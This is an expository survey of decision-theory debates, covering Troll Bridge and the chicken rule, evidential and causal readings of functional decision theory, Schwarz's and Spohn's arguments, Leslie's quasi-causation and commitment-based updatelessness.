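Demski's post *Troll Bridge* presents results by Sam Eisenstat showing that the chicken rule leads to a different failure. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if she crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10 to her, not crossing is worth 0, and crossing when the bridge blows up is worth −10.

In the version aimed at EDT, the agent is certain of everything she can prove. She crosses if she assigns probability zero to crossing, which is the chicken rule, and she stays if she assigns probability zero to staying. Otherwise she picks the act with the higher conditional expected value, and stays if they tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if she crosses because of the chicken rule.

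The argument uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a sufficiently strong system of logic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the sentence "if the agent crosses, she gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that S is provable and that she crosses.
2. She is certain of whatever is provable, so she expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. She can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
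3. The chicken rule must have made her cross.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and she gets −10.
5. So if S is provable, S is true, and steps 1 to 4 prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.

She is now certain that crossing would get her −10, so she stays. Demski points out that she would stay even if the loss from the explosion were only a millionth of a unit.

This looks like a mistake, because the bridge would have been safe if she had crossed in the ordinary way. Suppose she assigns probability *e* to her reasoning having gone wrong in the way that triggers the troll. If she weighed this risk normally, crossing would have an expected value of 10(1 − *e*) − 10*e* = 10 − 20*e*, so she would cross whenever *e* was below one half.

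An agent who intervenes can make this calculation. The state of her beliefs is upstream of her output, so she holds it fixed when she sets the output to "cross". The proof fails for her at step 2. Even if she could prove that she gets −10 *if she crosses*, this wouldn't settle what she would get if she *were* to cross, which is what she bases her decision on.

Demski calls the problem "the real smoking lesion". Unsound reasoning corresponds to the lesion, crossing to smoking, and the explosion to cancer. The problem is a better example than the original in one way, because the agent can know all her desires. She only has to be unable to prove that her own logic is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system strong enough for the argument can prove its own consistency.

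One commenter defends her reasoning in a simpler version of the problem, where the agent acts only on what she can prove and the troll blows up the bridge if she crosses and her logic is inconsistent. The commenter argues that she is right to stay, because to cross she would first have to prove that crossing was safe. That would also prove her logic consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. Demski agrees that an agent who can't weigh risks may reasonably stay in this version, but still objects to how she reaches her conclusion. A chess player has to work out what follows from a move before deciding whether it is bad. A player who starts by assuming that only an irrational player would make the move might avoid a good move merely because she always avoids it.

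Experience doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent tries crossing at random, we can have the troll count random exploration as a dumb reason, and a similar proof still works. Demski describes an agent based on a logical inductor that crosses safely many times, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

Troll Bridge separates conditioning from intervening only if we already know which facts depend on the agent's output. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives the abstract example behind it, as an objection to Scott Garrabrant's conjecture about how to define logical counterfactuals. One act pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while the other pays 5. Under the conjecture, the first act can appear to have a bad consequence that it intuitively doesn't have. A functional agent who relied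 on the conjecture's counterfactuals would make the evidential agent's mistake. To cross the bridge, she needs a graph in which her output doesn't affect whether her reasoning is sound, and nobody has a general method for constructing one.

### Repairing the evidential version

One way to condition on an output with probability zero is to take a limit, as Demski did to extend the screening-off theorem to agents who never explore. A *conditional oracle* is an imaginary device that applies this idea to computer programs. It answers questions about what one program will output, given what another outputs, and its answers must be limits of those it would give if every possibility had some chance of occurring. An evidential agent who consults such an oracle provably takes the $10.

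The method is less reliable for a sequence of choices. Suppose a first agent can take a payoff of 0 for both agents or let a second agent choose between 1/2 and 1. The method can result in the first agent always passing the choice on and the second always picking 1/2. In the nearby cases that define the limit, the first agent is more likely to take 0 when the second would pick 1. The second agent therefore accepts the lower payoff because of a threat that has probability zero.

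Taylor proposes avoiding impossible suppositions by letting the agent's source code depend on its policy. Suppose a robot reads its source code, A, does X, and later asks what would have happened if it had done Y. The question seems to be about a world where A has an output that A can't have. Taylor answers that a robot with a different policy would have had different code, B, and would have seen B when it looked. This is close to Kocurek's contingent reading of "my decision function", except that Taylor also changes what the robot has observed. The spurious proof about the $5 bill is then no longer a problem, because proving that A takes the $5 doesn't determine what a robot with other code would get by taking the $10. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule.

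The proposal has the odd consequence that supposing the robot's code had been different also changes the past, because its programmers must have written something different. A commenter worries that worlds where the programmers wrote that code might be very unlike ours. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that going left yields 10 and going right yields 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a robot that would go right even after that experience. Such robots might exist mainly in worlds where going right yields 100, in which case our robot would go right in order to resemble them.

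Taylor replies that the functional alternative is even stranger, because it requires us to imagine that going right really maximizes the robot's utility. Taylor also compares the worry to the smoking lesion and expects the proposal to have a lot in common with EDT. That seems correct, because the robot treats its choice as evidence about what kind of robot it is, and so about the world that produced it. Functional theorists reject this reasoning in the original smoking lesion problem.

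### Equal values from different calculations

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski tries to combine the two approaches. Demski concludes from the Dutch book argument described earlier that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal her conditional ones, so EDT gives the right values. But in Troll Bridge, an agent who *calculates* her counterfactual expectations by conditioning can talk herself out of crossing a safe bridge. Demski therefore wants the two expectations to be equal in every situation the agent really faces, but lets them differ in situations she only imagines.

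On the bridge, the agent would act on her counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing. If S were provable, her conditional expectation would fall to −10, but her counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. She would then cross because crossing looks good, not because of a chicken rule, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. Step 3 therefore fails, so she never proves S. In the real situation, her conditional expectation also remains 10, and nobody ever observes a difference between the two expectations.

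If the troll instead blew up the bridge whenever the two expectations differed, Demski thinks it would just be punishing everyone who doesn't decide as EDT says. Evidential agents don't cross either, so the agent would no longer have a safe crossing to miss.

Demski hasn't constructed an agent like this, and the difficulty is explaining where its counterfactual expectations come from. The agent can't just have a fixed belief that crossing is worth 10, because it has to be able to learn that some bridges are dangerous. Demski suggests constraints that would make the two kinds of expectation converge as the agent gets feedback, without forcing counterfactual expectations to follow every proof. If this could be done, EDT would be right about the values but wrong about how to calculate them.

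### Logical XOR blackmail

Hebbar describes a case in which the two versions seem to recommend different acts even in the situation the agent actually faces. In ordinary XOR blackmail, an evidential agent can refuse to pay by using the probabilities she had before the letter came. Hebbar replaces the letter with a proof. Early in life, before she has heard of updatelessness, an agent proves that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no logical influence on whether she dies.

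An agent who conditions on burning the $10 becomes certain that she will live, so she burns it, while an agent who intervenes holds the probability of her death fixed and keeps the money. Forgetting an observation doesn't help the first agent, because she has learned a theorem, not an observation.

It isn't clear that anyone could be in this position. Neither version lets an agent update on her observations, because she would then risk counting her copies twice. So she can't have learned the theorem from a trustworthy predictor. Hebbar finds it hard to imagine how she could deduce the theorem if burning the money had no logical influence on her death. But a theory might need to give the right answer even in a case that turns out to be impossible.

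If we accept the case, the conditioning agent could still refuse to burn the money by being updateless about logic as well. Before she found the proof, her disposition to burn $10 was no evidence about when she would die, so she would have committed herself to keeping the money. The two versions would then agree again. But an agent learns what her source code does by reasoning about it, and if she goes back to the beliefs she held before doing any of that reasoning, she has little assurance that they connect her policy to its results correctly.

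Hebbar remains undecided between conditioning and intervening, and wants a decision theory to give "the right answer 'for the right reason'". By that standard, it matters whether the agent keeps her $10 because she would have committed herself to doing so or because burning it wouldn't save her. A commenter adds that if reasons are what matter, we should ask what it means for a decision to have good consequences before we consult our intuitions about cases.

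### Agents who are uncertain of their own policy

Recent work on learning agents reproduces some of FDT's results without logical counterfactuals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents who treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting. Such an agent is uncertain which of many possible universes she is in, each described by a program that includes her own policy. When she considers an act, she gives more weight to the universes in which she performs it. If another agent in those universes resembles her, she also changes her expectations about what that agent will do.

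In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent treats her own cooperation as evidence that her twin will cooperate. The paper contrasts this with the causal approach, in which she would ignore the evidence from their similarity. She never has to ask what would happen if a fixed function had an impossible output, because she is uncertain which function she has.

The paper also proves that a group of such agents will converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium* if each agent's initial beliefs give some probability to the truth about the universe, including the others' policies. Game theorists call this condition a "grain of truth". In the equilibrium, each agent does almost as well as she can according to her own beliefs, including her beliefs about what her acts indicate about everyone else.

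This is a rigorous form of EDT, but it reproduces only part of FDT. The agents update on what they observe, so one who finds herself safely in the city has no reason to pay the driver. They would also treat an act as evidence about any common cause they were still uncertain about, such as the habits of their nation. The method works only while the agent is uncertain about her own policy. If she knew it exactly, she would again be conditioning on an event of probability zero whenever she considered another act.

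### Verdicts, formulas and reasons

FDT and its evidential version overlap mostly in their verdicts. They agree on most of the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares use to argue for FDT. They disagree about exotic problems such as Troll Bridge and logical XOR blackmail, but also about more ordinary ones that involve near-twins or statistical predictors. People who reason somewhat alike are far more common than exact copies, and someone who forecasts a choice is more likely to use background statistics than a simulation.

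Even if the two versions agreed completely, FDT would not be a form of EDT as Jeffrey understood it. Jeffrey's agent conditions on her act and on everything she has learned. The evidential version of FDT recommends a different act from hers in all five of the earlier problems with an informative observation, so an evidential theorist who wants to count FDT as an evidential theory has to give up Jeffrey's verdicts in those problems.

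The formulas are equal for some graphs and unequal for others. The same is true of the evidential and causal formulas, and nobody concludes from the umbrella example that CDT is a form of EDT. The claim is true in a looser sense. If "functional decision theory" names any theory that evaluates outputs of a decision function, as the footnote's phrase "an evidential version of FDT" suggests, then one such theory is evidential, but Yudkowsky and Soares defend a different one.

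EDT and FDT can recommend the same act for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that EDT already recommends cooperating with a twin, but they say that FDT reaches this verdict by a method more like CDT's. An EDT agent conditions on her act and cooperates because doing so is good news about her twin, while an FDT agent intervenes on her decision's output and cooperates because her twin's choice depends on it. Both reasons support cooperating with an exact copy, but when a predictor goes by nationality, only the evidential reason supports taking one box. Lewis's complaint about managing the news applies only to an agent who acts on that reason.

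## Arguments that functional decision theory is a form of causal theory

Yudkowsky and Soares call functional decision theory (FDT) "a cousin of CDT", and some definitions of CDT are broad enough that FDT might count as a version of it. Some philosophers have also tried to derive FDT's verdicts from ordinary causes.

### The special-case argument

Stalnaker's original version of CDT defines expected utility using the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I were to take one box, it would be full". In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz observes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to define it the same way through much of their paper. If so, FDT is a special case of CDT as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Jordan Howard Sobel and Joyce conceive it. They all hold that an act's value depends on what would happen if the agent performed it, and functional theorists would disagree with them only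 about what would happen.

In Newcomb's problem, on the usual reading of the conditionals, the agent's choice makes no difference to what is in the opaque box, so she should take both boxes. But if the prediction would have been different had she chosen differently, Stalnaker's formula gives the same values as FDT.

Schwarz wants an argument for this second reading. He considers a case where the box is in plain view and empty, and the predictor has sometimes been wrong. Asked what the agent would get if she took only that box, an English speaker would naturally answer "an empty box", but a functional theorist has to answer "a million dollars". The earnings of one-boxers don't support the second reading, because they have no bearing on what an English sentence means. Following Terry Horgan, Schwarz grants that a "backtracking" reading, on which the past would have been different, can become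 available when the predictor is very reliable. But the ordinary reading remains available, and is more natural when the predictor is less reliable.

Even if the second reading were correct, "causal decision theory" would be a poor name for a theory whose conditionals don't track causes. Schwarz credits John Collins with essentially this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition is narrower than Stalnaker's formula because it requires the probabilities of outcomes to depend causally, not merely evidentially, on the agent's options. The agreement between two distant calculators is neither causal nor merely evidential, so FDT fits neither side of that contrast. Gallow separates the two issues differently in *Decision and foreknowledge*, arguing that some supposed problems for CDT are really problems for theories of subjunctive supposition.

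### Acts that never happen

Schwarz argues that the special-case reading can't be right in general. However we read conditionals, "if she were to refuse, she would refuse" is trivially true. So a theory that values refusing by what would happen if she refused must evaluate it using only scenarios in which she does refuse. FDT breaks this rule in blackmail cases by using scenarios in which she doesn't.

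Suppose that the blackmailer who predicts whether the agent will pay mistakenly threatens 0.05% of the people who would refuse. That error rate is low enough for a functional agent to refuse. But in 99.95% of the scenarios she considers in reaching this decision, nobody threatens her, so she has nothing to refuse. If we count only the scenarios in which she actually refuses, she is threatened and loses $1,000,000 in all of them, so she should pay.

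A LessWrong user replied to Schwarz that the person receiving the threat might be only a hypothetical version of the agent, whose refusal prevents the real threat. The act would then occur in every scenario after all, even if only in the blackmailer's imagination. A causal agent who suspects she is a simulation reasons similarly. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself.

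The difficulty comes from updatelessness, not from the kind of dependence FDT uses. An agent who set the output of her decision function and then conditioned on the threat would consider only scenarios in which she is threatened and responds, so she would also pay. The special-case reading survives Schwarz's objection in the original Newcomb problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, where the agent observes nothing informative.

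Schwarz recommends that functional theorists stop making claims about what would happen if the agent performed an act, and instead say that an act's value depends on what would happen if FDT's output were that act. Functional and causal theorists would then use the same kind of supposition but apply it to different propositions.

### Joyce's theorem

Yudkowsky and Soares also connect FDT to CDT through Joyce's representation theorem. The theorem concerns an agent's preferences and judgments of likelihood, both under various suppositions. If these satisfy Joyce's axioms, she ranks her acts as if she were maximizing expected utility. Joyce left the kind of supposition partly open, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional theorists can use their own kind, which must respect logical as well as causal constraints.

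However, the axioms limit what counts as a supposition, and Schwarz thinks FDT violates the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem. One requires the agent's revised probabilities to be coherent, which brings back Schwarz's worry about supposing a mathematical falsehood. The other requires her to be certain of whatever she supposes. When she supposes that FDT recommends refusing the blackmailer, she gives only a 0.05% probability to actually refusing, since she probably won't be threatened.

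A functional theorist can answer the second objection by applying the theorem to outputs instead of acts. An agent who supposes that her function outputs "refuse" is certain, under that supposition, that it does, even if she never has to act on it. This reply leaves the worry about coherence unanswered, and it gives up the idea that supposing an act is equivalent to supposing that FDT recommends it, which Schwarz takes to be the basis of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim.

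Observations cause another difficulty. Say the agent has received the threat and is certain that her function outputs "refuse". Because she already believes this, supposing it should change nothing, but in the functional calculation the probability of a threat drops from 100% to 0.05%. She could avoid this by applying Joyce's theorem to the preferences she had before the threat arrived, but then she needs a further reason to act on those preferences now. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a LessWrong post, makes the general point that the theorem doesn't determine how an agent should use suppositions when she makes several decisions in sequence.

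Even a successful repair wouldn't make FDT a causal theory, because the theorem also covers EDT. It might not do much to justify FDT either. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that such theorems can't show that agents ought to maximize expected utility.

### Deciding before the prediction

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn argues that causal theorists should one-box and can do so without adopting any new kind of dependence. He had defended two-boxing since 1976.

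The usual causal graph has a node for the agent's act but none for the decision behind it. Spohn adds a decision node, which represents the agent's whole state of mind in deciding, including her beliefs, her desires and the intention they lead to. If she decides before the predictor makes its forecast, her decision can cause both the forecast and the act. Setting the decision node gives one-boxing and two-boxing the same values as in FDT, but every arrow in the graph is causal in the ordinary sense.

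Ellery Eells had drawn a similar graph in which some unknown factor influences both the decision and the prediction. Setting the decision in that graph doesn't change the prediction, so two-boxing is better. Spohn instead makes the decision itself the common cause of the act and the prediction. Like Eells, he thinks the agent knows her own decision as she makes it, which would normally screen off her act from the prediction. But he leaves this knowledge out of the model she uses to compare her options. An agent following functional decision theory likewise sets aside any certainty she has about her output.

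Spohn finds the idea easiest to accept in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make her feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner checks her intention, and she keeps the money whether or not she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't intend to. Spohn answers that she should decide before midnight, and that being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so she hasn't decided yet if she expects to decide again at noon.

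In Newcomb's problem, the agent may not hear about the boxes until the predictor has filled them. Spohn suggests that she was already committed to one-boxing by being rational, and that deliberation reveals this commitment to her. People believe that there are no polar bears in Africa long before they consider the question, and they might have commitments in the same way. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account.

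Neal objects that Spohn's view contradicts common sense, since people can reconsider an earlier view and reach a quite different conclusion. In Neal's version of the problem, participants have plenty of time, as well as pencil and paper, to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. Neal considers this essential, because any deliberation before the prediction might influence it. He and Spohn could therefore agree that an agent should one-box if her decision causes the prediction, but they disagree about whether it does in Newcomb's problem.

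Spohn also has to justify one-boxing in the usual graph, where the decision has no node. The act and the prediction remain correlated after he removes the decision node, so he needs an arrow between them. If the arrow ran from the earlier event to the later one, it would lead from the prediction to the act, and the agent would cut it when she set her act. If the prediction came after the act, the arrow would run the other way and remain in place. Spohn thinks the timing shouldn't matter, because the decision causes both events in either case. He therefore always draws the arrow from the act to the prediction, and treats it as a "shadow" of their common cause, not as backward causation. But a two-boxer could also treat the two cases alike, by cutting the arrow in both.

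### A mental state or a logical output

Spohn's node has one clear advantage over the functional one. An agent who supposes that she had decided differently is supposing a different state of mind, which is perfectly possible. She needs neither a theory of impossible suppositions nor a graph of logical dependencies. But the two nodes have different effects, so setting them can lead to different choices:

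| Situation | Sets her own decision state | Sets the output of her decision function |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor observes a decision she has already made | One-box | One-box |
| The predictor works out beforehand what she will later decide | Two-box | One-box |
| She plays against an exact copy in another room | Defect | Cooperate |
| A craving to smoke directly causes cancer | Refrain | Smoke |

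In the second situation, the agent has no settled view when the predictor studies her. The predictor calculates what she will conclude from the considerations she will later face. Her later decision can't cause this forecast, but the forecast depends on what her decision function outputs. FDT therefore recommends one-boxing without assuming she had already made up her mind.

In the third, her state of mind doesn't cause her copy's state of mind, so intervening on hers doesn't change the copy's choice. The same is true in MacDermott and colleagues' purely physical graph.

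The last situation is Spohn's variant of the smoking problem, in which the desire to smoke causes both smoking and cancer. He says that a rational agent should not even have the desire. His decision node includes the agent's desires, so setting it can remove the craving. For a functional agent, the craving is an input to her decision function, and changing the output doesn't remove it, so she might as well smoke. If the *intention* to smoke caused the cancer instead, the functional agent would also refrain.

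### Quasi-causation

Spohn requires the agent's decision to come before the prediction. Leslie drops this requirement in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991). He imagines a deterministic universe made of two mirror-image halves, each containing a replica of him. If he kills a bird with a stone, his double kills one too. He doesn't cause the second death, but he can ensure it, because if he threw a stone, his double would too. Leslie calls this relation *quasi-causation*.

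Unlike ordinary causation, quasi-causation works in both directions, since each double quasi-causes what the other does. It can also run backward in time. If a predictor has a computer model of an agent, and the model runs faster than she does, her choice quasi-causes the model's earlier choice, which then causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Leslie therefore one-boxes and cooperates with his replica.

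He also argues against relying on dominance. Suppose that an actor watches the agent and tries to copy her choice in a prisoner's dilemma, but sometimes fails. Her choice then causally influences his. Yet in the usual table of four outcomes, defecting still looks better in each column. The fact that defecting looks better in the table is therefore no evidence that the two choices are independent.

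Quasi-causation comes in degrees. In one of Leslie's examples, two prisoners who both stay silent each get a million minutes of freedom, and a prisoner who confesses alone gets one minute more. Leslie seems to assume that each gets one minute if both confess. Staying silent is then better if their choices match with probability above 0.5000005. Leslie thinks that such small correlations are common, and that a person who votes might quasi-cause hundreds of similar people to vote.

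Leslie doesn't count the kind of correlation in the smoking lesion problem as quasi-causation. If a gene causes both smoking and a disease, a smoker doesn't quasi-cause her identical twin to get the disease. She may quasi-cause the twin's behavior, but not the genes that explain it. FDT makes a similar distinction between predictions and lesions, but Leslie's relation is broader because it doesn't require two people to compute the same function. If genes made two people's choices match 60% of the time, Leslie would count each as influencing the other imperfectly. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating would then be worth an expected $600,000 and defecting $401,000. An FDT agent who shared no function with the other person would defect.

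Leslie's two verdicts are hard to get from a single rule. Suppose the genes are the only link between the twins' behavior. If the agent conditions on her smoking, she raises the probability that her twin smokes, but also the probability that her twin has the gene and will get the disease. If she treats her smoking as an intervention, she changes neither probability. To let the twin's behavior vary while holding the genes fixed, Leslie needs something else that the twins share, such as a common decision function. His description of quasi-causation also relies on the claim that his double would throw a stone if he did, which is the kind of conditional Schwarz wanted an argument for. The mirror universe example makes the claim attractive for exact replicas, but much less so for people who are only somewhat alike.

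### Choosing a character

Another way to keep CDT is to explain the appeal of FDT by applying CDT to more than just acts. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill does this with *global* causal decision theory, which evaluates characters and rules as well as acts by their effects. It can favor a cooperative character even when others can't recognize it directly, for instance if the agent will face many prisoner's dilemmas or if people offer chances to cooperate only to those who have cooperated before. MacAskill says similar points apply to blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker.

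Global CDT evaluates a character only by what it causes. If an agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself in a sealed room, her cooperative character does not cause the copy to cooperate, and it costs her $1,000. Global CDT therefore recommends a character that defects, while FDT recommends cooperating.

The answer also depends on when we evaluate the character. In the desert, a disposition to pay the driver saves the hitchhiker's life. Once she is in the city, keeping the disposition costs her $1,000 and gains her nothing, unless someone will test it again. So global CDT can explain why she should have become a person who pays, but not why she should remain one after reaching the city.

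### Binding and modifying oneself

A causal agent who foresees this could commit to paying, or rewrite her own decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, under CDT, she should stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already in progress.

Suppose a causal agent can rewrite her own decision procedure on Tuesday. One predictor studied her on Monday, another will study her on Wednesday, and on Friday she will face a Newcomb problem from each. Both predictors are 99% accurate. On Tuesday she can still influence Wednesday's forecast, so she makes herself one-box against that predictor, for an expected $990,000. She can't influence Monday's forecast, so she still two-boxes against that predictor. If Monday's predictor anticipated the rewrite, she can expect only $11,000 from its boxes. A functional agent one-boxes both times and expects $990,000 from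 each.

The two problems differ only in when the prediction is made. Yudkowsky and Soares think a correct theory should endorse its own use, so they count this inconsistency against CDT. They report, however, that Simon Burgess and Joyce accept it as rational. They add that precommitting takes foresight and can use up resources, while an agent using functional decision theory needs no preparation.

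### A general commitment

The July 2026 proposal to treat updatelessness as a commitment would replace these separate precautions with one. The agent commits now to doing whatever it *would have been* good to have committed to, and later acts on that commitment, much as someone might get up early because she resolved to the night before. According to the proposal, this commitment is almost tautologically worth making and gives the same recommendations as FDT.

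From a causal standpoint, it isn't tautological. A commitment made on Tuesday can influence Wednesday's predictor, but extending it to Monday's predictor costs $1,000 and has no good effects. A causal agent would therefore prefer a narrower commitment that excluded earlier predictions, and would end up like the agent who rewrote herself. The reply offered in the proposal is that hardly anyone has studied a human closely enough for the exclusion to matter. That may be true of people, but the agreement with FDT then depends on a fact about the world.

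It also matters whether the agent can break her commitment. If she can't, she has no choice left when she faces the bomb, but if she can, CDT tells her to take the right-hand box and live. Spohn's agent has the same problem at noon with the toxin in front of her, and Spohn deals with it by ruling out reconsideration.

The case for the broad commitment also depends on how an agent should work out what committing would have achieved, which the proposal doesn't specify. If she uses ordinary causal reasoning, Monday's forecast stays the same whether or not she commits on Tuesday, so committing costs her $1,000. If she reasons as FDT recommends, Monday's forecast would have been different too, and committing gains her $979,000. To justify a commitment that covers earlier predictions, she therefore has to assume the kind of dependence that separates FDT from ordinary CDT.
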